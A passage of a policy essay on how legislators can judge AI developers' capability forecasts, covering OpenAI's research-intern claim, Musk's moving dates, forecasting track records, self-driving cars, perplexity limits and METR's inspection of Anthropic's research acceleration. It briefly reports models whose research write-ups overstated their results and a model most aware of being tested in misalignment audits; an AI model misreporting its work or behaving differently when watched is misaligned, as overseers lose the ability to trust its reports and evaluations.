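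The absence of an attack is weak evidence against the forecast, because the companies had added guardrails. The forecast looks about right, but nobody can score it without a number for "substantial risk".

### The research intern

In October 2025, Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. He added that the company might totally fail. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that "according to our measurements" the company had reached the first goal. It used "intern" to mean a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

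Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and judged the result. Much of the published evidence is about use. Agents put in 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation, and the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day. These figures would rise with spending even if the research got no better. To its credit, OpenAI also published less flattering evidence on results. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a researcher had to step in at least once.

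This was also a goal rather than a forecast. A company can work towards its own goal and choose a definition of success that it can meet. The March 2028 goal will be a better test if OpenAI publishes its measure of an automated researcher well beforehand and lets an outsider apply it.

### Musk's moving date

In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI smarter than any one person would arrive around the end of 2025. At Davos in January 2026 he gave the end of 2026 instead, according to the Chinese news report *马斯克预测:AI将在5年内超越全人类集体智慧* (新浪网, 2026). In August he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. A month later he said AI would surpass people in every field by 2028 at the latest, according to Jin's report for a Russian technology site, *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (2026).

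*Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026) treats Musk's 2024 and August 2026 claims as one forecast with the date pushed back. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, is a little unfair here, because doing anything digital is not quite the same as being smarter than any person. But Musk's predicted date moved by 24 months in the 28 months between the two statements, so by his own reckoning the goal had come only four months closer. Marcus twice offered to bet Musk a million dollars and got no reply.

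### "Late 2026 or 2027" in December 2026

Anthropic's best-known forecast has not yet failed, and its deadline depends on which version is used. Clark told LaHood that the company expected truly transformative technology at the end of 2026, which is this month. The web summary's date, "late 2026 or early 2027," leaves a few more months. The letter to the White House sets no deadline before January 2029.

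By early December Anthropic had not announced that powerful AI existed. Amodei wrote in September that a slowdown might provide a year or two "before models reach critical levels of capability", which implies that he thought models had not yet reached those levels. The forecast looks most accurate in mathematics, where OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI, to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September. These are among the most famous open questions in mathematics. However, powerful AI would have to reach that standard in most fields, and there is no agreed test for that.

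Amodei's later dates fit the letter better than they fit the summary. In January 2026 he wrote of two years, and in June of one or two more years of scaling, which together point to a date between mid-2027 and mid-2028. In 2025, Redwood Research had worried that if the early 2027 forecast was wrong, Anthropic would admit it late or never instead of revising the forecast during 2026. The dates did move during 2026, but readers have to compare the essays with the summary to notice.

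### The record so far

Some of the verdicts below come from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that covers prominent predictions about AI. Its list includes Altman's forecast that AI agents might join the workforce in 2025.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, July 2023: "substantial risk" that AI supplies all the missing steps to a biological weapon, absent guardrails | July 2025 to July 2026 | Not ruled out for Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic |
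| Musk, April 2024: AI smarter than any one person | End of 2025 | Missed | Marcus; AI Forecast Ledger |
| Altman, January 2025: AI agents may join the workforce | End of 2025 | Missed | AI Forecast Ledger |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | September 2025 at the latest | About 50% at Anthropic soon after the deadline; over 80% by May 2026 | Amodei said true; Redwood Research and AI Forecast Ledger said missed |
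| OpenAI, October 2025: an automated research intern | September 2026 | Met | OpenAI |
| Musk, January 2026: AI smarter than any one person | End of 2026 | Open | Nobody yet |
| Anthropic, March 2025 web summary: powerful AI | Early 2027 | Open | Nobody yet |

Every favourable verdict in the table came from the forecaster, and outsiders judged every forecast they graded a miss. This is partly because only the company can run the tests that would settle a claim about its own models. Outsiders also pick the boldest claims to grade, and can be strict. Altman said only that agents "may" join the workforce, and by late 2025 agents were writing about half of Anthropic's merged code, so a more generous judge might have called his forecast a partial success.

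### Scoring whole groups of forecasters

Single cases can't show whether developers are worse forecasters than anyone else. The broadest recent comparison is *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) by Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, who checked 18 months of forecasts in October. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly the only group to overestimate it, and only slightly.

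| What they forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a maths problem of Millennium Prize difficulty | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
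| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters but still underestimated it. He had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a maths problem by December 2027, which gives a Brier score of 0.86. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few to predict AI's progress in mathematics. Marcus, who was right about Musk, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

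Todd's comparison is uneven because the superforecasters and experts gave numbers on set questions, while company leaders mostly gave interviews. He also took a side in the debate he is reviewing, arguing in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. But his figures are public, and he reports his own misses.

He offers a rule of thumb that what company leaders said would happen in six months actually took six to eighteen. The code forecast fits this rule, at the slow end. A moderate slip can be a reason to start on a law now, although people who point out that developers' dates slip usually mean it as an argument for waiting. Suppose a developer forecasts a capability in two years and a law takes two years to come into force. If the forecast is exactly right, a law begun today takes effect just as the capability arrives. If the capability is equally likely to arrive at any time from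 two to six years from now, the law would be in force for two years beforehand on average. Stretching the rule from six months to two years is a guess, though, and a date that slips far enough, like Musk's, becomes a reason to wait.

Other assessments of past forecasts give different results, mainly because they cover different forecasts. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed a survey in which 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, predicted how capable AI would be by the end of 2025. Their median forecast was almost exact on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark (40% against 40.7%), and somewhat too high on a test of software repairs (88% against 80.9%). It was far too low on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges (62% against 82%). Some respondents had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny, but companies did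 publish high scores on this test.

The same people forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. Their average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% each time, though three questions are too few to prove much. Nobody could score a question about persuasion, because OpenAI, which sets the categories in its framework, had removed that one in April 2025.

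Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better on the 2025 questions than those who expected them later. Accuracy about next year's benchmarks is therefore weak evidence for a person's view of the 2030s, and officials should be careful about rewarding a good short-term record. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* similarly found that superforecasters and specialists in a tournament on existential risks were about equally accurate on short-run questions, and that neither group beat simple algorithms.

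Forecasters who predicted rapid progress have graded themselves too. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes a scenario in which automated research leads quickly to superintelligence. In early 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace the scenario predicted. Todd puts the pace at 70% to 90% by autumn. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had by then moved their forecast dates slightly earlier.

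AI Forecast Ledger had settled five forecasts by September and found one correct. *2025 in AI predictions* likewise concluded that predictions about that year had mostly been too optimistic, and said the likely reason was that people who make notable predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from it. Todd, by contrast, scored people who had answered set questions, whether or not they had anything dramatic to say. An official who hears mostly from prominent forecasters gets a sample more like the Ledger's than Todd's.

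### Self-driving cars

A decade earlier, developers of self-driving cars publicly predicted when the technology would arrive, while lawmakers were deciding how to regulate it. In August 2016 Ford promised a car with no steering wheel or pedals in a commercial ride service by 2021. A month later John Zimmer, co-founder of Lyft, wrote that self-driving cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. In October Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017.

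Companies developing self-driving cars asked Congress to remove legal barriers. In March 2016 Chris Urmson, who ran Google's car project, asked senators to give the transportation secretary new authority to approve self-driving cars quickly. Urmson was more careful than most about dates, and had said a few days earlier that the cars might arrive in three years in some places and thirty in others. Missy Cummings, a Duke University roboticist, told the same hearing that they were "absolutely not ready for widespread deployment". Gill Pratt of Toyota's research institute said in January 2017 that nobody in the industry was close to a car that could drive itself everywhere. He testified to the House the next month.

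The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act by voice vote that September. The bill would have barred states from setting their own rules for the design and performance of self-driving cars. It would also have gradually raised the limit on sales of cars that did not meet existing federal standards from 2,500 to 100,000 a year per manufacturer. The Senate's version stalled over safety objections, and in March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona.

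In 2021, when Ford's and Lyft's promises were due, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, was running a driverless taxi service in the suburbs of Phoenix with a few hundred cars. Ford had no such service, and in 2022 it closed Argo AI, the self-driving company it had funded. Lyft sold its self-driving division in 2021. Musk's coast-to-coast drive did not take place in 2017. The bill's ceiling was hundreds of times larger than the leading fleet, and states would have spent those years without power over a technology that barely existed. The technology did arrive later, and by spring 2025 Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week.

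### Why the car forecasts ran early

Much of the difference lies in how often a machine is allowed to fail. Nidhi Kalra of RAND, who testified beside Pratt, and her colleague Susan Paddock had calculated how far a self-driving car must drive to show that it is as safe as a human driver. There were then about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. A self-driving car with the same rate would have a chance of e^(−1.09m/100,000,000) of covering m miles without a death. That chance falls to 5% at about 275 million miles, so a company needs that many miles without a death to be 95% confident that its car is at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

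Unreliability matters far less in mathematics, where checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A model that solves a problem in only 5% of its attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in fifty independent attempts. Developers had the computing power to run many attempts, so AI could succeed while it was still unreliable.

Todd's account of his own mistakes explains why outsiders were slow to see this. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he set his forecasts about halfway between that trend and the older, slower one, but the faster trend continued. He had also misread the test scores, which rise roughly steadily on a logarithmic scale, so going from 2% to 4% is as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

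Company leaders' forecasts were too early in both fields, by years for self-driving cars and by months for AI, if Todd is right. Outsiders were no more reliable. Cummings and Pratt were right to doubt the car makers, but most people who doubted the AI companies on benchmarks were wrong. Outsiders can usefully ask what kind of task a new forecast concerns. AI agents in ordinary workplaces look more like self-driving cars, because employers need them to be right nearly every time, and Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on jobs or GDP by now. But revenue grew faster than expected. Epoch AI's 421 forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion. Customers are therefore paying for unreliable AI sooner than the history of self-driving cars would suggest.

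For regulation, the distinction matters most with dangerous capabilities. Cyberattacks resemble mathematics in that a hacker can try a thousand times and needs to succeed only once, so a developer's forecast date for them deserves only a small discount. Making a biological weapon takes a long series of laboratory steps that must all work, so a forecast date for it deserves a larger discount, though a patient group can repeat a step that fails.

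## Testing a forecast from outside before it falls due

A developer's record shows how far to trust its forecasts in general, but a legislator has to judge a new forecast before its date arrives. Without the developer's help, outsiders can restate the forecast so that it could be proved wrong, compare it with measured trends and with independent forecasts, compare what the company tells different audiences, look at its spending, and listen to former employees. These checks overlap because most of them rely partly on facts that the companies chose to publish.

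### Restating the forecast

In Reuters' summary, the chief executives warned the Security Council that AI systems "could soon improve themselves". An outsider can restate this as a testable forecast: "By the end of 2028, some company will train a leading model for which AI systems chose the experiments, ran them and settled the design, while people only approved the budget. Probability: __%."

An official can send the sentence to the company and ask for the number. If the company doesn't answer, the official learns little, since a lawyer may have advised it not to. But if the company rejects the wording, it has to explain what it meant.

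When an outsider restates a company's forecast, the company can later disown the new version. The new version may also be too narrow, as Sarma and colleagues think forecasting platforms' definitions of AGI are. Writing both a strict version and a generous one helps, because if a rule makes sense under both, officials can act before anyone settles the definition.

### Measured trends

METR measures the longest task a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. In March 2025 it found that this time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that the best score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster that October. A forecast that only extends these trends takes less trust to accept than one that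 departs from them.

A single benchmark can suggest a plateau in AI progress that isn't there. The newsletter Understanding AI tracks scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can hardly score much above 93%. A plot of only the later scores would show progress leveling off because the models were nearing that limit.

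Trends are also, according to METR (2026), a lagging measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research, since nobody can observe a capability until a model has it. Outsiders usually have to wait longer, until the company releases the model.

The hardest problem is working out why a trend line has bent. Anthropic's models began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025, and METR, which examined the company from inside, attributed most of the current speed-up to AI assistance. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the pace of improvement in OpenAI's models also doubled once, in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to explain it. That doubling came with training models to reason at length, and Anthropic may have got the same gain later. If so, its progress should now follow a steeper straight line, whereas if AI assistance is the cause, the line should keep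 bending upwards. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation in the second case gives superintelligence within a year. The size of the speed-up is also uncertain, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, with METR's estimates running from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

### Tests with answers the models have not seen

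Forecasts that AI will soon do AI research are easier to test directly, by giving a model a problem that people have recently solved and checking that it hasn't seen the solution. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by Epoch AI. Models had to invent a training method as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but the paper on the method was already in their training data, so this version of the test was no longer valid for them.

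Other trials support the same conclusion. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports on agents that spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers, with the papers' authors as graders. The agents did all the engineering but made no substantial progress on the questions. In *Introducing RSI Bench*, Yi and Gosai (2026) scored 13 models on 45 research tasks by how much of the gap between a working baseline and the best possible score each model closed. The top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, averaged 29.7%, and no model averaged more than 6.2% on tasks about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

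A tool can make researchers much faster while they still supply the ideas, so these results don't necessarily contradict the reports of rapid acceleration inside companies. A perfect score on RSI Bench may be beyond any person, so 29.7% does not mean that the model is 30% as good as a researcher. A few thousand dollars also buys far fewer attempts than a company can make for itself. A poor result is decent evidence against a claim that AI can already replace researchers, but weaker evidence about what it will be able to do next year, especially for models that improve as fast as these.

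### Which yardstick

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about what a trend line should measure. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Companies usually quote its natural logarithm (about 0.69 for a perplexity of 2), and a lower number is better. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761 on a sample of OpenAI's own code, and an unreleased model from November scored 0.732.

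Perplexity does not hit a ceiling as exams do, and a company can measure it before the later, riskier stages of training. It also made Pachocki's forecast partly testable. He expected further "transformative capabilities" once models reached 0.68 to 0.70, and proposed that companies agree not to cross certain limits until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's score fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards. At the faster rate, the score would fall from 0.732 to 0.70 by about February 2027 and to 0.68 by about March. At the slower rate, it would reach 0.70 in 2028 and 0.68 in 2029. Outsiders can check those dates if OpenAI keeps publishing its scores, but nobody can check the rest of the forecast, because Pachocki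 wrote that he did not know what the capabilities would be.

The faster rate may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the sudden improvement is two years of ordinary research taking effect at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, partly because OpenAI tested on code while training its newer models more heavily on code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested 19 models that anyone can download and got much the same results with code, web pages and other text, which should ease Ord's worry somewhat.

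Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing his own company's figures and arguing against perplexity as the basis for a limit. His main objection is that perplexity misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards successful attempts at tasks. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) sets out his evidence, which uses OpenAI's models and Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index:

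| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that perplexity tends to give a lower bound on capability "but not an upper bound".

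Kaplan also argues that companies could easily game a perplexity limit. Customers do not pay for low perplexity, so a company could raise it without hurting its product. To look weak on a test of finished models, the company would have to spoil the product or lie. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme case of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could be extremely capable. The paper still favours a limit if a reasonable third party judges compliance.

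Kaplan's third objection is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards small models with heavy reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent Claude models, scores for misaligned behaviour fell as the pretrained model got larger, from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. He calls this preliminary because the largest model was also the most aware that it was being tested.

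Anthropic's preference does not look especially self-serving. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces, which lowers the score per piece, so a careless common limit would stop Anthropic first. But Claude Fable 5.2 also slightly leads GPT-6.2 Astra on the index Kaplan prefers, so a limit based on that index might stop Anthropic first too.

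The gaming and safety objections apply to a limit but matter much less for testing a forecast. The objection about reinforcement learning applies to both uses. Ivanov found that among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose about half as fast (52%, with a range of 35% to 75%) as at the frontier of downloadable models. If closed models behave similarly, perplexity alone would miss roughly half of the progress being forecast.

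Computing power, the measure used in current law, looks worse than either. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. Anthropic disclosed in December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. A legislator who tracked only the size of training runs would have missed these models.

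### Independent forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and AI company staff. In the first results, from November 2025, the average member expected 23% of the panel to say in 2030 that the world most resembled a "rapid" scenario, in which AI does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. If a developer's date is much earlier than the panel's, the developer should be able to explain what it knows that the panel does not.

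Todd found that experts have also underestimated the pace of AI progress in the past, so a gap between their forecasts and a developer's does not prove the developer wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because forecasters read the developers' statements and update on them. Cotra, for example, called METR's report on Anthropic the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, and much of the report's evidence came from Anthropic's own data.

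People who bet on prediction markets lose money when they are wrong, but a market's price applies only to the event specified in the contract. The American exchange Kalshi has offered a contract on when OpenAI will announce that it has achieved AGI, so its price is a forecast of the announcement rather than of AGI itself. Contracts that settle years from now also tie up bettors' money. With interest rates at 5%, a guaranteed dollar in three years is worth only 86 cents today, so the price can understate the probability unless the exchange pays interest.

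The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned, gives no date. Its January 2025 edition reports that some experts thought progress could be slow, while others thought it could be rapid or extremely rapid. The report is therefore most useful for rebutting a developer's claim that experts agree.

Independent forecasters can also separate claims that developers tend to combine. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) became much more confident that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate until it reached superintelligence. Limited computing power for experiments could still prevent that acceleration. The first claim alone may make a rule against automated research urgent, but the case for a treaty on superintelligence depends more on the second.

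### What the company tells others

Comparing what a company tells different audiences works best when it would want them to believe different things. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Within about a week, it had told them that the threshold was met. Cotra read the company's safety policy and METR's findings and thought it had already crossed the threshold. Because the company may count a doubling that it only expects, outsiders can't tell when it crossed.

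Staff are a third audience, and an outsider can check their reports for consistency against the rest. Anthropic's staff say informally that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. Cotra estimates how much researchers' labour would have to speed up to double overall progress. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, alongside more computing power, so they would have to improve two to three times as fast to account for the whole speed-up. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which raises her estimate to about 10.

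The match with 12 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the required labour speed-up depends on labour's assumed share of the research input. If that share is 70% instead of half, an improvement of 2.5 times requires a speed-up of 3.7 times. At 30%, the required speed-up is 21 times. Almost any figure the staff gave would have fitted some reasonable assumption about that share.

Comparing what a company tells different audiences doesn't reveal exaggeration if the company exaggerates to all of them in the same way, and outsiders rarely see what it says privately. Prospectuses are also biased, because a company's lawyers want them to list every conceivable danger.

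### Spending and contracts

If a company believes its forecast, it should act on it. Kokotajlo told the Senate that, by recent estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic each spend around half their computing power on AI research and development. That fits a belief that automated research is near, since they could use the same computing power to earn money from customers. He proposed cutting the share to about 10%, and said that if companies that promise to slow down mean it, the trend lines towards automated research will bend downwards. This test is good but slow, for the reason METR gives about lagging measures.

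A prudent company may also spend less than its sincere forecast implies. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that a company that bought computing power based on the most optimistic dates could go bankrupt if the revenue came even a year late. A company that privately expects slow progress, on the other hand, might buy heavily to serve current customers. Spending mostly shows whether a company expects growth, and nearly all of these companies do.

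Contracts are more revealing, because both sides have money at stake. When OpenAI and Microsoft revised their agreement in October 2025, they agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft evidently did not want OpenAI to be the only judge. A legislature could reasonably ask for the same protection before letting a developer's announcement trigger a rule.

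### People who have left

Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in September 2024 that insiders and the public differed most in their views of AGI. She said policy discussions often treated it as science fiction or marketing, while many people inside companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic thought they might build it in 10 or 20 years, and some thought it could be as close as one to three.

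Her account is more informative than a chief executive's date because it describes a spread of opinion. It also bears on the suspicion that developers privately think their forecasts are nonsense. She says the companies took the goal seriously, but only some of their people expected to reach it soon.

Kokotajlo's estimate of a 50% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028 is similarly useful, and has the advantage of including a number. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected the refusal to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. That is good evidence of sincerity, since he was risking far more money than he would have by writing an essay.

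Kokotajlo's sincerity does not make him representative of AI developers' employees, because alarmed employees are more likely than contented ones to resign and testify, and senators are more likely to invite them. Former staff also lose access to unreleased models, so their knowledge of them soon goes out of date. Kokotajlo partly made up for this by quoting a current OpenAI researcher, Dan Selsam, who had written that he barely looked at raw code any more.

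### "As soon as late 2026 or 2027"

Anthropic wrote in a March 2025 letter that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It defined powerful AI by four properties: Nobel-level ability in most disciplines, full use of a computer, reasoning alone through tasks that take hours, days or even weeks, and control of laboratory and factory equipment. A strict version of the forecast is that one system will have all four by the end of 2027. Because Anthropic wrote "could" and "as soon as", a fairer version is that the chance of this was at least 10%. Testers can observe the last three properties, but there is no agreed test for Nobel-level ability, which matters most. This makes restating the forecast the hardest of the six checks to finish, although it is the easiest to begin.

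METR's data cover the ability to work alone. Two weeks after the letter, METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then Anthropic's newest model, had a time horizon of about one hour. An outsider could have extended the trend from there at the long-run pace, the pace implied by Epoch's 40% acceleration, or the still faster pace METR saw in 2024 and early 2025.

| Time horizon doubles every | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
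|---|---|---|
| Seven months | 9 hours | 29 hours |
| Five months | 21 hours | 111 hours |
| Four months | 45 hours | 362 hours, or about nine working weeks |

Models would therefore complete tasks of several days half the time by the end of 2027 if the trend held, and tasks of several weeks if the faster pace continued. Progress has since been faster than Epoch's trend as well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 140.5 on Anthropic's version of the index, and Epoch's rate of 16.6 points a year would have taken the company to about 170 by November 2026, but its best internal model scored 186.3. No score on the index corresponds to the ability of a Nobel Prize winner, though, and in the research trials, which come closer to testing for that ability, models contributed little original work.

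Independent forecasts were more cautious. If we treat the Forecasting Research Institute's 23% as a probability and spread it evenly over the years to 2030, it gives about a 10% chance by the end of 2027. The letter also cites the International AI Safety Report to support its claim that AI would advance dramatically in two to four years. An official who followed the footnote would have found that the report also considers slow progress possible.

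Comparing what Anthropic told investors with what it told the White House is a weak test of its forecast. TechCrunch reported in April 2023 that Anthropic had told potential investors that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". That fits the date in its letter to the White House, but the company had reason to sound confident to both audiences. In the letter, Anthropic also warned of "concerning improvements" in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ability to help with biological weapons, though it had released the model under its ordinary safeguards. The warning and the release are consistent if the model had improved but was still below the company's threshold for stronger safeguards, and the letter would have been more informative if Anthropic had explained this.

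Spending would have badly misled an outsider. Anthropic had projected that one training run would draw five gigawatts. With chips like Nvidia's H100 running at a third of their peak speed, a cluster drawing that much power could perform 10^26 operations in about a day, and most Claude models of 2026 used less than that in total. Anyone who watched for five-gigawatt training runs as a sign that powerful AI was on schedule would have concluded that it was far behind, but the company's scores were ahead of the trend because better algorithms had made up for the smaller training runs.

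Judging by Toner's testimony, given six months before the letter, the date was at the early end of opinion inside the companies. "As soon as" was therefore a fair description, but the web summary's "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" was not. If the chance stays the same from year to year, as assumed earlier, Kokotajlo's estimate implies about a 32% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2027. Powerful AI requires more than automated AI research, so for powerful AI 32% is closer to an upper limit than a best guess.

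The checks that yield a number give probabilities from about 10% to about 32%, though they concern slightly different capabilities. In the earlier example, an expensive rule was worth adopting if the probability exceeded 20%, and a disclosure law if it exceeded 10%. A careful outsider could not have told Congress whether this forecast justified the expensive rule, but could have said that the disclosure law would roughly break even at worst.

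## Inspection inside the companies and legal duties that cover forecasts

The outside checks put Anthropic's best-known forecast between 10% and 32%, a range that includes the point where an expensive rule would have been worthwhile. The company holds the information that could narrow such a range, like the scores of unreleased models. A government can have someone inspect that information, or it can punish the company for misdescribing it. Anthropic's claims about how much AI is speeding up its own research have recently come under both kinds of scrutiny.

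### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubled pace of progress, so METR tried to measure the pace. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they interviewed around fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, though Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that METR got more access than it had expected. METR did not ask to use the unreleased models itself, so it relied on the interviews and Anthropic's data.

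METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch index to compare how fast the company's scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's internal data mattered most for the recent scores. METR knew when most employees had got access to each unreleased model, so it could plot models that the public had never seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that these internal models rule out the possibility that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The released models alone would leave that possibility open.

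| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including evidence it could not publish | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The 95% interval is too narrow because it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models or assumptions. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, where someone can grade the answer. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown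 calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, but did not mention that limit.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other causes had mattered more in late 2025. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and now tried far more of them, but another thought hiring was the biggest factor.

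The guess of 80% affects whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold. As Zinner explains it, the policy compares the current pace with two baselines: the fastest sustained progress the company has seen without much help from AI, and the pace it would expect now without that help. If the pace has risen from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2, and doubling that would require a pace of 2.4. The current pace is double the old pace but only 1.67 times what Anthropic would expect without AI, so people who accept all of METR's numbers could still disagree about the threshold.

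### What METR could not publish

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reports that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and Anthropic's forecasts of how future models would score. Lorica notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A legislator would most want to check that finding, but Anthropic withheld the details of possible bottlenecks.

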